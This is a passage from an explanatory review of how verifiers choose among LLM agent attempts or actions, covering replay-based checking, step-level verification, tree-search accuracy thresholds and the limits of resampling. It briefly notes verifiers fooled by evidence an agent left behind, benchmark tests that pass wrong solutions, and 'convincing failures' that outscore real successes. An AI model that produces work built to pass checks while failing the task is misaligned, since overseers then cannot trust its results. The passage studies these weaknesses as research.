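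Sun and colleagues then tested whether a verifier does better if it can inspect the result of each attempt. They replayed each attempt's commands to restore the computer's final state. Their verifier listed the task's requirements without seeing the attempt, ran checks on the restored files and programs, and ranked the attempts by the outcome. The same model, GPT-5.6-luna, also scored the written records using Kwok and colleagues' method, but without score probabilities.

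| Verifier | 36 tasks with mixed results | All 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, reading the records | 24 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading its own records | about 28 | about 78 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, running checks | 30 | 80 |
| Oracle | 36 | 86 |

When GPT-5.6-luna only read the records, 77% of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often determined which attempt it chose. Running checks helped, as tools helped the judges in earlier tests. But the evaluation is generous, because it counts a task as solved if any attempt tied for first place succeeded.

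The six remaining errors had three causes. In two tasks, the verifier approved a failed attempt because it relied on evidence the agent had left behind. In two others, it interpreted a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check, in one case because the check needed an image-recognition model.

The oracle also makes errors, because it relies on the benchmark's own tests. One task is to write a fast program that finds an eigenvalue and eigenvector of any small matrix. The benchmark accepted one attempt after testing it on only one ordinary matrix of each size, but Sun and colleagues' verifier found a matrix for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the instructions. With more attempts, the oracle counts more of these mistaken passes as successes, so the headroom looks larger than it is.

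Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, studied the same kind of choice across search, coding, reasoning and tool use. As the number of attempts grew, the oracle's success rate rose, but the agents' own choices consistently fell short of it. The researchers call this shortfall, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues also measure, the "verification gap". Despite the gap, the agents may still have chosen better than at random.

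### Choosing before each step

A verifier can also choose among proposed actions before the agent carries one out. It then has to choose without seeing what each action leads to, unlike the models in the test where Chae and colleagues revealed the outcomes.

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested this method, which it calls VEGAS, on agents that do household tasks in simulated homes. At each step, the agent proposes 16 actions with its reasoning for each. The verifier reads the instruction, the earlier actions, the current view and one proposal, then reasons about whether the action is correct. It does this five times per proposal, and the agent carries out the action with the largest share of "yes" verdicts.

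The existing training data contained only successful attempts, so Singhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write a failed version of each. The mistakes included picking up the wrong object and trying to grasp a tennis racket before finding it. They also had o3 explain whether each action in the successful and failed versions was correct. They trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

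The agent and the verifier both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Both benchmarks test instructions and tasks that differ from those in training.

| Success rate | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 65% | 44% |
| With the untrained model as verifier | 64% | 44% |
| With the trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

The untrained model was not useful as a verifier, although o3 judged that ten proposals included at least one correct action 89% of the time. This counts against the hypothesis that judging is easier than acting, at least for small models that judge without hindsight. But the comparison favors acting, because only the agent had trained on expert attempts.

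The trained verifier helped most with long tasks. On LangR instructions that involve more objects than in training, success rose from 25% to 34%. On EB-ALFRED, the verifier helped in five of six categories but lowered success from 48% to 41% on tasks that describe objects by their appearance. As the number of model calls grew, majority voting among proposals improved less on EB-ALFRED than the verifier did with the same number of calls.

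Some of the gain may come from o3's knowledge. But a leading model isn't essential, since success on LangR was 69% when a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote the training examples. The trained verifier also raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model more than 20 times its size, from 30% to 38% on EB-ALFRED. The verifier had learned to judge these particular tasks, which the larger model had never trained on.

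*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing at each step with choosing among finished attempts. In both cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose from three candidates. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of web search, terminal use and programming.

| Acting model | No choice | Best of three actions at each step | Best of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
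| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 |

Choosing among finished attempts beat choosing at each step on both search benchmarks, where the evidence an agent has found helps show whether its answer is right. But choosing at each step did as well or better on the two benchmarks that involve building a whole code repository, where a capable verifier can stop a mistake before later work depends on it. These mixed results suggest that hindsight is not the main source of a verifier's value.

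DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a far stronger model than the agents, so these gains may reflect its skill at the tasks. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reviewed its own proposed actions and rewrote those it judged unproductive. Its score fell from 37.1 to 30.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 40.9 to 39.3 on a search benchmark, but rose from 42.8 to 44.4 on one of the repository benchmarks. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged and rewrote the actions instead, all three scores improved.

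### How accurate a verifier tree search needs

Tree search relies more heavily on verdicts than choosing among complete solutions does, because an early wrong score for a partial solution can misdirect the whole search. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White et al., 2024) compares tree search with re-ranking, which generates several complete solutions and submits the one with the highest score.

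Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and programs for grade-school mathematics problems. They controlled the verifier's accuracy by taking scores based on the right answers and inverting a fixed share of them at random. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the verifier was right 80% of the time or less. It began to do better at about 90% accuracy, but took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

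That threshold is based on random errors, but real verifiers also make systematic ones. On Spider, one of the query benchmarks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the correct query above the incorrect one in 90.0% of pairs when it could see the results of running them. Even with this verifier, tree search did no better than re-ranking, solving 66.0% of the problems compared with 67.0%.

However, execution results made the verdicts much more accurate. On Bird, a harder query benchmark, CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on such pairs rose from 49.4% to 79.6%. Nearly all of this gain came from a simple check that rejected queries that wouldn't run.

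Verifiers have since improved, but not past 90% on long agent tasks. The best accuracy that Kwok and colleagues report for pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts is 81.2%, with GPT-5.5 writing the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplying the score. Later work shows that agents can benefit from less accurate verifiers. Koh and colleagues' tree search on real web pages improved GPT-4o's results on WebArena. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, choosing among nine actions per step instead of taking the first raised the success rate from 49.8% to 54.3%. The 90% threshold therefore applies to a particular search method on short programs, not to every use of a verifier.

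### More attempts and convincing failures

Making more attempts raises the oracle's success rate, but it doesn't make the verifier more accurate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) pointed out that unit tests and model judges pass some wrong solutions, which limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt, when the developer uses one of the accepted attempts at random:

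success with N attempts = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and a is the share that are both accepted and successful. As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, the verifier's precision, and never exceeds it.

In the worked example, a is 0.36 and s is 0.54, so the limit is 66.7%. The table shows the results for that agent and verifier, assuming the developer picks an attempt at random whenever the verifier rejects them all.

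| Attempts | Chosen | Oracle | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.4% | 64.0% | 60% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 92.2% | 49% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 100.0% | 44% |

The share of headroom recovered falls even though the verifier's accuracy stays the same. Comparing this share between tests with different numbers of attempts, such as SWE-bench Verified (three attempts) and Terminal-Bench (five), is therefore misleading.

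When a verifier picks the highest-scoring attempt, the success rate can fall as attempts are added, not just level off. Suppose 2% of the agent's attempts are failures so convincing that they outscore every success, and the verifier ranks everything else correctly. The chosen attempt succeeds 84% of the time with five attempts, 67% with 20 and 13% with 100, because a larger set is more likely to include a convincing failure. Iyengar shows that the limit of the success rate as attempts increase depends on the proportion of successes among the very highest-scoring attempts, which can be higher or lower than the average among accepted attempts.

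Using more judges may not solve the problem, since different judges often make the same mistake. In one set of mathematics answers that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote lowers precision if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Voting lowered precision on those mathematics answers but not on a set of science questions.

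### Actions that an agent can't repeat

Choosing among finished attempts requires running each one in a separate copy of the environment. This is easy for code repositories and terminal tasks, but not for booking flights, where each attempt may buy a ticket. A developer could run the attempts in a simulation, but the chosen one is useful only if the same actions have the same effects on the real website.

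Choosing before each step avoids this problem because the agent carries out only the chosen action. But the verifier then has to predict what each action will do, as the agent does, so it can't use hindsight on the tasks where hindsight should help most.
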